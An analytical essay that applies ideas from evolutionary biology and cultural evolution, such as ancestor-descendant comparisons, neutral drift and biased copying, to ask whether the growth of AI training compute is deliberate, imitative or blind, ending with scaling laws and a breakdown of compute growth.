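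A single line through all models from 2018 to 2022 rises by 0.9 orders of magnitude a year. When the two groups are fitted separately, the 102 models below the size gap grow by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, and the 27 above it show no trend. Much of the apparent growth therefore came from a cluster of very large models. But splitting models by size also flattens the slope within each group, because models too large for the lower group are left out of its average. Villalobos and his colleagues warned that the split might overfit a small dataset.

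They considered several explanations:

- Derek Jones, who first noticed the gap, suggested that models above about 50 billion parameters needed specially built computing facilities. Most models on both sides of the gap had used chips that anyone could rent, however.
- Up to about 20 billion parameters, a model could be trained on one machine with 8 or 16 chips. Larger models had to be split across machines, which took a lot of engineering work, so going from 20 to 40 billion might cost more than going from 40 to 60 billion. Developers did not mention this as a major factor in their decisions.
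- A finished model with 20 billion parameters fitted on a single chip, and one with 40 billion did not. The research collective EleutherAI gave this as a reason for stopping at 20 billion.
- Companies had more computing power than universities. That could explain why some models were small, but not why large companies trained models on both sides of the gap and none inside it.
- GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier language model, so developers who wanted to beat it started from its size, while others worked on different problems.

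Villalobos and colleagues found the most support for the last explanation, though they doubted that it accounted for the whole gap. That explanation also implies that a gap should follow every sudden jump in size, but none followed a similar jump by the word-analysis model Word2vec. The gap had already narrowed from one order of magnitude to 0.54 orders of magnitude by early 2022, and they expected it to disappear within a couple of years. Models have since appeared inside it, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade-2 of 2026, with 30 billion parameters.

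### Comparing ancestors with descendants

The most powerful test compares many ancestors directly with their descendants. If both large and small ancestors usually have larger descendants, the trend is driven. If only small ancestors tend to have larger descendants, a lower bound on size is the more likely explanation. The bias can be slight. *Body Size Evolution in Extant Oryzomyini Rodents* reports that the palaeontologist John Alroy found descendants among North American fossil mammals to be 9% larger than their ancestors on average, an increase that would multiply size tenfold if repeated 27 times.

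Ancestor-descendant pairs are hard to identify because fossils rarely show which species gave rise to which, and living species alone are a poor substitute. *Turtle body size evolution is determined by lineage‐specific specializations* finds no directional trend in turtles, but notes that one is hard to detect without fossils. A list of the AI models on sale would have the same weakness, because developers withdraw old ones.

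In *Cope's Rule in a modular organism*, Lee Hsiang Liow and Paul Taylor had no family tree for their 1,169 cheilostome species, so they treated any older species in a genus as a possible ancestor of any younger one. This gave 3,434 pairs from 128 genera. Such pairs overlap heavily, since ten species of different ages form 45 pairs, but at most nine of those species can be descendants of the others. In a stricter version, they therefore allowed each species only one descendant, chosen at random, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. They compared the results with pairs formed without regard to age. Within genera, younger species were often larger. Across the whole group, the best-supported of five models was stasis, with 57% of the weight.

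### Successive versions from eight developers

AI developers number their models, which makes successive versions easier to pair. The table uses compute estimates from Epoch AI's list, with GPT-3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 added. Each factor is a model's compute divided by that of the model before it.

| Developer | Versions in order | Change at each step | Rises | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 | 67×, 1.05×, 1.7×, 1.7×, lower | 4 | 1 |
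| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 | 2.2×, 0.9×, 4.4× | 2 | 1 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 1.5 Pro | 0.3× | 0 | 1 |
| xAI | Grok-2, Grok-3, Grok 4 | 15×, 1.1× | 2 | 0 |
| Zhipu | GLM-4, GLM-4-Plus | 3.0× | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral | Large, Large 2 | 1.9× | 1 | 0 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B, Llama 4 Behemoth | 1.4× | 1 | 0 |
| Inflection | Inflection-2, 2.5 | 1.0× | 0 | 0 |

That makes 11 rises, 3 falls and a tie. If rises and falls were equally likely, a result at least this uneven would occur 5.7% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. The result depends on which pairs are counted. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but Google sold "Pro" as a smaller class of model than "Ultra". Without that pair, the probability drops to 2.2%.

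Many of the changes are also too small to trust. Estimates based on test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the ratio of two estimates with independent errors is off by a factor of about 3. The only rises larger than that are from GPT-3 to GPT-4, from Grok-2 to Grok-3, and from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4. The drop from Gemini Ultra to 1.5 Pro is also more than threefold, and Epoch's separate analysis supports a fall from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. These three rises and two falls are not evidence of a bias in either direction.

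Worse, several estimates assume the growth that the test is meant to detect. According to *Compute-intensive models*, a table of large training runs, the figure for Mistral Large 2 relies partly on how much Mistral would probably have increased compute since its previous model. Inflection-2.5's developer said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which implies 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than Inflection-2 used. Epoch raised the figure to match Inflection-2's because the newer model performed better, which turned a fall into a tie. Epoch also reasoned that Claude Opus 4 almost certainly took more compute than Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was larger. Leaving out the rises to Mistral Large 2 and Claude Opus 4 gives 9 rises and 3 falls. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 15% of the time.

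The sizes of the steps are more informative than the count. Excluding GPT-5, which has no figure here, the steps averaged a 2.2-fold rise on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 1.7-fold. The moves to GPT-4 and Grok-3 account for about 60% of the total growth, and no fall in the table is comparable to either. Flagship series may well have an upward bias, but much of it seems to come from occasional very large jumps. Nearly all the models compared were large to begin with, so we would need similar estimates for series of small models to tell whether the bias acts across the whole range of sizes.

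### Models that copy one another

All these probabilities assume that each pair is separate evidence, but developers watch each other. After OpenAI released GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, Meta built OPT-175B and the research collaboration BigScience trained a model with 176 billion. Treating the three models as separate choices of size would count one decision by OpenAI three times.

A standard formula shows how much information such copying removes. If the sizes of n models have an average correlation of r with one another, they are worth about

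n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent models when one estimates their average. Fourteen models with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about three. A larger dataset helps less than one might expect, because the number of independent models can never exceed 1/r, however many copies one adds.

Steps by the same developer are also related, since they share its budget, staff and data centres. A cautious analyst could count each developer once, by its overall change. On that count, six of the eight developers in the table rose, one fell and one stayed level. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven 12.5% of the time. This count still treats the developers as independent of each other. A better method would record which earlier models influenced each developer and estimate the correlation from those links, much as biologists use a family tree to allow for shared ancestry.

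The estimates also depend on each other. Analysts derived the figures for Grok-2 and Inflection-2.5 partly from comparisons with GPT-4, whose 90% range runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An error in GPT-4's figure would affect the other two.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Openly available models have much better records of descent. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. The data accompanying an adapted model can include a tag that names the original. The researchers followed these tags to build family trees, some with many generations. To measure how alike relatives are, they used only fine-tuned models, which developers make by training an existing model further. They left out merged models because those have more than one parent.

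The study then compared related models by the text of their metadata, which briefly describes each model's licence, languages, task and other properties, giving rare terms more weight than common ones. As expected, models from the same family had more similar metadata than random pairs. But siblings, models adapted from the same parent, resembled each other more than they resembled the parent.

Random changes would produce the opposite. Suppose that each child changes a given trait with probability u. It matches its parent with probability 1 − u, but two siblings both keep the parent's version with a probability of only (1 − u)². Even if every child that changes switches to the same new version, siblings match with probability

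(1 − u)² + u²

This exceeds 1 − u only if u is above one half. So siblings can be more alike than parent and child only if some traits change in most children, and in the same way. Laufer and his colleagues also concluded that changes were frequent and directed.

However, the direction need not reflect a preference. Fine-tuning software often writes part of the description automatically, so children made with the same tools share phrases that the parent lacks. Siblings also carry a tag naming their shared parent, which the parent itself lacks. If such tags stayed in the compared text, they would add to the resemblance between siblings.

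The results for individual traits are easier to interpret. Among 320,065 parent–child pairs, the licence changed in 15%, usually from restrictive or commercial to more permissive, sometimes in apparent breach of the original terms. Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted these changes, and 84% of the changes followed that order, compared with about half if they had been random. Fine-tuned models also listed fewer languages than their parents and moved towards English alone. Across adapted models of all kinds, documentation was about half as long as the parent's, and in roughly 30% of cases its wording marked it as automatically generated. The main task changed in 23% of pairs, and 95% of those changes followed a single order. Laufer and colleagues call such one-way change "drift", although neutral drift has no preferred direction.

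None of this tests whether training compute grows, because the metadata do not record compute. The trees could help with such a test if developers added compute figures. But Epoch's totals include the compute used to train the original model, so a fine-tuned model always has a higher total than its parent, however little training was added. Comparing ancestors with descendants would therefore show a rise in every pair unless the comparison counted only the new training done for each model.

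## Deliberate choice, imitation and blind variation

People who call the growth of training runs "directed" may mean that new models tend to be larger than the ones they succeed, that developers keep and copy larger models more often than smaller ones, or that someone intended training runs to grow. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, treats the first two as separate sources of change in human culture. Comparing successive models can show that new ones tend to be larger, but not whether anyone intended this.

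*An Experimental Test of the Accumulated Copying Error Model of Cultural Mutation* (Kempe, Lycett and Mesoudi, 2012) reports an experiment that produced growth nobody intended. The researchers put 200 volunteers into 20 chains of ten. Each volunteer saw a picture of a stone handaxe at the size the previous person had left it, and tried to resize a second picture to match it exactly. The typical error was about 3.4%, and the chains drifted apart roughly as fast as random errors would predict. In half of the chains, the second picture started at its maximum size and volunteers tended to leave it slightly too large, so the average size rose from one person to the next. Random errors alone would produce such a rise about 1% of the time. In the other chains, where the second picture started small, the average did not change significantly.

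The procedure caused the bias, and a developer's planning could be biased in a similar way. A company that starts with every chip it owns and cuts back may end up with a larger run than a company that starts with a few chips and adds more.

The table gives an example of each combination of the three.

| New models tend to be larger? | Larger models copied more? | Growth intended? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
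| No | No | No | Developers vary sizes for unrelated reasons and copy each other at random |
| Yes | No | No | Chips get cheaper, so the same budget buys a larger run every year |
| No | Yes | No | Developers build on whichever models perform best, and these happen to be large |
| Yes | Yes | No | Chips get cheaper, and developers also build on the best performers |
| No | No | Yes | A government calls for larger runs, but no developer changes its plans |
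| Yes | No | Yes | Every developer plans to triple its own last run and ignores the others |
| No | Yes | Yes | Investors who want larger models fund whoever happens to have made one |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Developers plan larger runs, and investors fund those that grow fastest |

Intention affects the average size only if it changes which models developers make or keep, so the average grows no more in the fifth row than in the first.

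### Blind variation and selective retention

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that people gain knowledge by trying variations without knowing which will work, then keeping the ones that do. *Without Miracles* quotes his claim that this process is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". The book also warns that no evidence could count against the theory if it is worded so that it is true by definition. Bickhard and Campbell (2003) argued more cautiously that variation and selection are in general the best explanation when a system fits some criterion.

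Variation can be blind without being random. According to Simonton's *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022), Campbell never required randomness, but he never defined blindness exactly. He gave examples and a few criteria, and later tried to replace the word with "unjustified". A developer who tested every size from smallest to largest would be searching systematically but still blindly, because the order would not depend on which size works best.

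Simonton proposes a formula for the opposite of blindness, which he calls sightedness:

s = p × u × v

Here p is the probability that the idea comes to mind at once, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a developer immediately thinks of a training run ten times larger than its last (p = 0.9), and the run goes well (u = 0.9). If small experiments had made success nearly certain (v = 0.9), sightedness is 0.73. If the developer had almost no idea whether it would work (v = 0.1), the run was just as deliberate but largely a gamble, and sightedness is 0.08.

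If the run fails completely, u is zero, so the formula makes s zero too, however good the developer's reasons were. A low score is therefore not evidence that the developer had no plan.

Campbell was mainly interested in the ideas people try out in their heads. Simonton once extended the theory to finished works, which are easier to count, but now considers that step misleading. Released AI models can mislead in the same way. A developer may consider a dozen sizes on paper and test a few cheaply before paying for one full run. Because outsiders never see the rejected ideas, a series of releases can look well aimed even if the developer came up with the ideas blindly.

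### Guided variation and biased copying

In the 1980s, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson built mathematical models of cultural change that distinguish altering a trait from choosing among existing ones. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) explain the difference in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*. In guided variation, people change a trait in a consistent direction through reasoning or trial and error, and others then copy the result without preference. In direct bias, people compare existing traits and adopt the ones they judge better, which makes some traits more common but does not alter any of them. Boyd and Richerson also modelled conformist copying, in which people prefer what the majority does, and the copying of prestigious people.

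Suppose three developers have trained runs of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. If all of them copy the largest, the average base-10 logarithm of run size rises by one and then stops, because there is no larger run to copy. If each triples its own run instead, the average rises by 0.48 every round, even if all three started at the same size. Acerbi and Mesoudi point out that direct bias (here, copying the largest run) needs variation to work on, while guided variation (here, each developer enlarging its own run) does not.

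Guided variation usually implies that people are learning to do something better. *Culture without copying or selection* describes a broader process, convergent transformation, in which some changes are more likely than others, whatever the reason. This process requires no insight. Growth caused only by cheaper chips would be an example.

*Blind and Incremental or Directed and Disruptive* (2021) argues that cultural variation can be directed in several ways and still be subject to selection. The paper therefore rejects the views of both scholars who dismiss evolutionary accounts of culture because people create new variants on purpose and those who defend these accounts by insisting that all variation is blind. If the paper is right, proof that developers planned the growth of training runs would not rule out selection among developers as a further cause.

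### Random copying

A practice can also become popular even when nobody prefers it. *Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) describes a neutral model in which each of N people holds one variant, such as a first name. In every round, each person copies someone chosen at random from the previous round or, with a small probability μ, invents a new variant. People copy common variants more often only because more people already hold them.

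Most new variants soon disappear, but a few become very popular, and nobody can predict which. Variants that appeared at the same time keep the same average popularity, while the differences among them grow. In simulations, Bentley and colleagues found that the share of variants with a popularity of v was close to a power law,

P(v) = C / v^α

with α between about 1.5 and 2. Such a distribution has a great many rare variants and a few that are thousands of times more popular. They found similar distributions in American first names, pottery motifs from Neolithic villages in Germany, and citations of patents.

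Suppose three of ten AI developers routinely train each model to be much larger than the last. If developers copy one another's practices at random and invent no new ones, this practice has a 30% chance of becoming universal, the same as its initial share. In the cases where it does, the spread takes about 17 rounds of copying on average. The growth in training runs would then be a driven trend, because all ten developers would be pushing towards larger runs, even though none of them had preferred that practice to any other.

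The result depends on what developers copy. If they copied only the sizes of existing runs, random copying could never produce a run larger than the largest so far.

The shape of a popularity distribution is weak evidence of random copying. Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012) found in *You Name It* that almost wholly deterministic forces govern the popularity of first names, although the distribution resembles pure neutral drift. They compare the rise and fall of a name to an infection with delay and memory. Changes over time are more informative. Kandler and Shennan (2013) studied such changes in early Neolithic pottery from Central Europe and concluded that neutral copying did not adequately describe them.

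The neutral model is still useful for finding exceptions. In *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds*, Herzog, Bentley and Hahn (2004) found that it explained 50 years of changes in the popularity of American dog breeds, except for large shifts in certain breeds. Status might explain such exceptions. *The Logic of Fashion Cycles* contrasts random copying with an older theory in which people of low status copy those of high status, who then abandon the fashion to remain distinct. If status drove the size of training runs, the most admired developers would be the first to stop scaling once everyone else had started.

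*Random Drift versus Selection in Academic Vocabulary* describes academics as prone to copying ideas and buzzwords from one another because they compete for citations.

### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed change

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population can adapt after its environment changes. One of the population's two lineages already behaves in the best way for the new conditions, while the other still behaves in the old way.

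Under Darwinian change, neither lineage alters its behaviour. The lineage with the better behaviour leaves more descendants and gradually takes over. If nobody has the better behaviour at the start, the population cannot adapt, because the model has no mutation.

Under Lamarckian change, the badly adapted lineage also learns. In each generation it closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour, and its descendants inherit the improvement.

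Under agent-directed change, that lineage first produces n variants of its own behaviour. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to a maximum of ρ. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, and learning then closes a fraction λ of what is left. The agent decides how many variants to produce. After one generation,

remaining gap = (1 − λ)(1 − ρU) × previous gap

where U is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 and four variants, U averages 0.8, so 48% of the gap remains on average. Learning alone would leave 80%. After five generations, the figures are 2.5% and 33%.

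Part of this advantage comes from the assumption that every variant moves in the right direction and only the distance is random. The variation is not blind in Campbell's sense. Lo and Zhao also show that the agent can control its search and still end up with behaviour nobody wanted. If the evaluator uses the wrong target, producing more variants leads the agent to the wrong behaviour faster.

All three kinds of change could occur among developers, though Lo and Zhao do not study the size of training runs. Companies might have fixed habits, and those whose habits suit the market would survive. They might adjust the size of each run after seeing how the last one turned out. Or they might decide how many trial runs are worth the money, pay for them, and keep the best plan.

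Learning of this kind slows down as the gap closes, so years of steady growth would require the target to move. Suppose the target, the best size, rises by 0.35 orders of magnitude every half-year, or fivefold a year. A developer that closes 20% of the gap every half-year will settle 1.4 orders of magnitude behind the target, and one that closes half will settle 0.35 behind. Both will grow fivefold a year, because their growth rate depends on how fast the target moves, so we can infer little from that rate about how developers follow the target.

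### Hard cases

The largest training runs can keep growing even if every laboratory is only trying to match its rivals. Suppose a fixed group of ten laboratories each try to match the largest run of the previous half-year but miss by a random factor, typically 1.7 in either direction. The largest of their ten runs averages 0.35 orders of magnitude above the target, so the record grows fivefold a year. Without imitation, unbiased variation could sustain that pace only if the number of models kept multiplying.

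Half of these models would be smaller than the one they imitated, but about 85% would be larger than their own developer's previous model. Whether the steps look biased upward therefore depends on which model counts as the ancestor. The version histories of eight developers, in which three of 15 changes were decreases, are compatible with this mechanism. However, the mechanism requires some laboratories to overshoot the model they imitate, because the record would stop rising if they could only fall short, for lack of chips or money.

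Deliberate plans can also cancel out. If five laboratories triple their runs in every round and five cut theirs to a third, the average logarithm of run size stays the same. After one round, an outsider could not tell these plans from ten coin tosses. After several rounds, an outsider could, because each laboratory keeps moving in the same direction. After four rounds, every laboratory is four steps from its starting size, whereas coin tosses would typically move it only two steps away.

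Suppose a laboratory orders 100,000 chips, receives 60,000, and trains on all of them for the planned time. The run is 60% of the intended size, and could be smaller than the laboratory's previous run even though the plan was for a larger one. If deliveries grow every year, the runs will grow too, at a pace that the chip supplier sets. One can test whether the laboratory also chose the size by asking what it would have done with twice as many chips. If it would have trained a run twice as large, the actual size reflects the supply and shows only that the laboratory wanted a run at least that large.

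Investors who fund only laboratories that scale up can create a trend toward larger models even if no laboratory favors them. Suppose 32 laboratories each toss a coin to decide whether to make their next model larger or smaller, and investors withdraw from every laboratory that makes a smaller one. After five rounds, one laboratory is left on average, with five increases in a row. Its history would look like a firm policy of scaling to anyone who hadn't seen the records of the 31 that closed. In practice, laboratories would soon notice what investors reward and start to plan larger runs, so selection among laboratories would lead to a bias in the models they make.

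In these examples, there can be no overall direction even though every decision is deliberate, and a strong direction can arise that no developer planned. Deliberate steps can even lead to a result everyone wants to avoid. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) repeatedly retrained an image-generating network on its own output. Within 15 generations, the network went from producing 30 distinct kinds of image to producing one.

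### Scale as a norm that sustains itself

*Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) argues that "bigger is better" has become a self-reinforcing norm. It traces the norm to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network whose developers expected better results simply from faster chips and larger datasets. Since then, a handful of benchmarks, or standard tests, have defined the state of the art, and scale has become the preferred way to set records on them. Researchers whose papers beat the benchmarks win awards, funding and permanent posts. Reviewers ask for large experiments that most university laboratories can't afford, so academics depend more on companies that already favour scale. News reports and regulations also treat larger models as more powerful.

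A simple calculation shows when such a norm can sustain itself. Suppose that scaling up costs a developer 4 units and brings a direct benefit of 3, plus up to 2 more in prestige and funding, in proportion to the share of other developers who scale. If all the others scale, the developer gains 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 by scaling too. If none do, it loses 1 by scaling. Universal scaling and universal restraint are therefore both stable, and the tipping point is where half of the others scale. If the direct benefit were 5, every developer would scale whatever the others did, so the norm would not be needed to explain why they scale.

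The disagreement is therefore about the direct benefit. Varoquaux and colleagues present results from six areas, including medical images, object detection and text, in which performance levels off as models get larger. They also report that performance varies as much among models of similar size as between models of different sizes. On tables of business data, decision-tree methods predict better than neural networks and use less compute. A useful household robot ran on a vision network with only 11 million parameters.

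Defenders of scaling can reply that developers have measured the returns and found them worthwhile. Varoquaux and colleagues acknowledge that larger models have beaten smaller ones on benchmarks for a decade or more. Scaling laws also let developers estimate how much a larger run will reduce a model's error. A larger run can still be rational despite diminishing returns, as long as the improvement is worth more than it costs. Much of the evidence that gains level off comes from specialised tasks and measures scale by memory or running time, so it reveals little about the value of more training compute for a general-purpose language model.

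Varoquaux and colleagues answer that benchmarks are poor measures of usefulness. Some models were trained on test questions, and a score on an academic test may not predict how well a model does a particular job. These problems weaken the benchmark evidence for scaling, but they do not show that scale brings no benefit. The evidence from Varoquaux and colleagues is stronger against the habit of using large models for every problem than against the largest developers' decisions to scale. Both explanations could also be true, with measured returns driving the largest companies and the norm driving those who imitate them.

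### Evidence that separates choice from copying

A plan dated before a training run is the most direct evidence that the developer intended the run's size. The plan should give a target and a reason, because a developer explaining the size afterwards can present a delivery problem as a strategy. The evidence should also include cancelled plans, since leaving them out would make developers seem better at achieving their aims than they are. A plan may still be copied from a rival, so it is better evidence of independent choice if it predates the rival's announcement or contains the developer's own measurements. Meta gave OPT-175B exactly as many parameters as GPT-3, which suggests imitation, since a separate calculation would rarely produce the same number.

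Changes in the returns to scale can also help distinguish choice from imitation. In the example above, suppose the direct benefit of scaling falls from 5 to 3 while the cost stays at 4. A developer that considers only the direct benefit will stop. One that also values the approval of others will continue as long as most of them do, because it still gains 1. Imitators change course only after someone else has, so the first developer to switch when a cheaper method appears cannot be copying the rest. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which would be evidence of choice if it was responding to better returns from post-training and not following a competitor.

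A developer's behaviour after its rivals stop scaling is harder to interpret. A developer that scales because others do should slow down once enough of them have stopped, while one that scales for the direct benefit should carry on. However, a chip shortage or a new law could stop every developer at once without any imitation. A rival's withdrawal can also make a larger run more attractive, because the developer that continues gains a lead. The clearest test would be a case in which rivals stopped for a reason that did not affect the remaining developer, such as a lawsuit or a failed data centre, and that developer's plans from before and after were both available.

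## How developers have set the size of their training runs

A developer that cares only about the direct benefit of a larger run has to estimate that benefit before paying for the run. Since 2020, developers have mainly done this with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of data and compute used to train it.

### From small runs to a budget

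The error that scaling laws usually predict is the loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text:

L = −(average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 14%. A loss of zero would mean that the model gave every correct token a probability of 100%.

Suppose a developer trains small models with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP and measures losses of 2.50, 2.26 and 2.09. Some of the loss will never disappear, because nobody can predict exactly how a sentence will continue. If this floor is 1.70, the remaining loss is 0.80, 0.56 and 0.39, so it shrinks by 30% with every tenfold increase in compute. That is a power law:

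L(C) = 1.70 + 0.80 × (C / 10²⁰)^(−0.155)

Extending the curve gives a loss of 1.83 at 10²⁵ FLOP, 1.79 at 10²⁶ and 1.77 at 10²⁷. In practice, developers use many more small runs and also estimate the floor, but the forecast still takes little compute. The three runs in the example together used about a ten-thousandth of the compute of a single 10²⁶ FLOP run.

The developer then has to price the improvement. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, or about $1 per 10¹⁸ operations. At that price, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $100 million and a run of 10²⁷ costs $1 billion, so the last 0.03 of improvement costs $900 million. The formula doesn't account for customers or rivals, and more compute helps at every point on the curve. A developer can use a scaling law to find out what an improvement will cost, but whether it pays for that improvement depends on what it expects to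 earn, how much investors will advance and how many chips it can get.

OpenAI reported in its 2023 GPT-4 technical report that it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth of the compute, but said that some other abilities remained hard to predict. Because customers pay for abilities, a developer that can forecast the loss accurately still faces much of the commercial risk.

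### Two rules for dividing the compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI published the first widely used formulas in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. If a developer divides compute between parameters and data in the best way, they found, the loss follows

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving it takes about a million times the compute. Returns diminish, but they do so predictably, and the pattern held over several orders of magnitude.

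Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most additional compute should go into a larger model. They found that the best number of parameters grew with compute, C, as C^0.73, and the number of training tokens as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute would therefore make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3, from 2020, had fewer than two training tokens for each parameter. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, had 280 billion parameters and about one token for each.

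Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula with separate terms for model size and data:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the floor, the second is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little text. For Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the second term is 0.05 and the third is 0.25, so most of the avoidable loss came from having too little text.

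Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should each grow roughly as the square root of compute. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. The formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most of their tests. They attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which controls how much each batch changes the parameters. Kaplan's team had lowered it on the same schedule in every run, which made models that had seen little text look worse than necessary.

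The new rule changed how developers divided a given amount of compute between model size and training text, and it made parameter counts a poor guide to the size of a run. If compute grows fivefold a year, parameter counts grow 3.2-fold under Kaplan's rule and 2.2-fold under Hoffmann's. A developer that switches from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's can release a much smaller model without cutting compute, as DeepMind did when it followed Gopher with Chinchilla. Many developers have since trained smaller models on more text than Hoffmann's rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run for customers.

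Scaling laws help developers divide a compute budget between parameters and training tokens, but they don't set the size of the budget. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used one. Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and fitted a law to the results. It then entered its budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and obtained a recommendation of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The model it built had 405 billion parameters, within 1% of the recommended number, and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

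### How developers describe the practice now

Public statements from 2025 and 2026 contain fewer formulas and more round numbers. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, on how the company prepared that run. The team was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to learn to train across several clusters at once because no single one had enough chips. OpenAI therefore chose the size first and then changed its methods, which is strong evidence that it scaled up deliberately.

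It is less clear whether OpenAI achieved the tenfold increase. Epoch AI's list of large models implies that GPT-4.5 took only about three times the compute of GPT-4. But Epoch has also used a figure of about $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining, which at Grok 4's cost per operation would buy 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or nearly ten times GPT-4's total. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the $200 million was an illustration and Tootoonchian may have been counting gains from better methods as well as raw operations.

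On the podcast Cheeky Pint, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, attributed most of the progress in AI to compute. "I think that fundamentally, it is about compute," he said, adding that the algorithm has to be able to make use of it. He credited OpenAI's early success to conviction about scaling. OpenAI's launch text *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the result of "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which suggests that OpenAI could not calculate the results in advance.

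The tone may have changed partly because pretraining is no longer the only thing to scale. In reinforcement learning (RL), a large part of post-training, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good attempts. Scaling laws for RL are newer than those for pretraining. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 chip-hours studying how RL scales. They fitted S-shaped curves of performance against compute and used them to predict the outcome of a 100,000-chip-hour run. An S-shaped curve levels off at a maximum that depends on the training method, so a developer who relies on one must consider whether to scale up the current method or first find a better one.

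### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Developers can increase training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI fitted a separate exponential trend to each of these for the top ten models since 2018, and repeated the fits on 500 resampled lists of models. The table gives the yearly growth factors, each with the range containing the middle 80% of the results.

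| Quantity | Growth per year | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 |
| All three combined, where all are known | 4.27× | 3.58–4.93 |
| Training compute | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62 |

The three factors, estimated separately, multiply to only 3.65, which is below the direct estimate of growth in compute, because Epoch knows the number of chips for some models and the running time for others. When Epoch used only models with all three figures, the product agreed with the direct estimate.

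On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth, the length of runs for a third and chip speed for a little over a quarter. Restricting the analysis to the top five models raises the share from chip numbers to 48%. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in chip speed to 1.6-fold a year. Epoch left out utilisation, for which it had only 22 estimates. Based on those estimates, utilisation may have grown about 1.1-fold a year, or 7% of the total growth, with a 90% interval that reaches down to zero.

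Developers control the three factors to different degrees. They decide how long a run lasts and how many chips it uses, up to the number they can get, while chip makers determine how fast the chips are. Nearly three quarters of the growth therefore came from the two factors that developers set for each run. Run length cannot keep growing 1.53-fold a year for long, because at that rate a four-month run would become one of more than nine months within two years.

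### What constant budgets would have bought

Faster chips are not the same as cheaper computation, because a faster chip may also cost more. To find out how much runs would have grown if nobody had raised their budget, one has to divide growth differently:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in operations per dollar

According to Epoch AI, the performance that a dollar spent on AI chips buys has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, after inflation. Training compute for the top five language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The share of the growth that comes from cheaper computation is then

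ln 1.49 / ln 5 = 0.25

or about a quarter. The rest has to come from higher spending. Epoch's separate estimate that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year fits well, because 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2.

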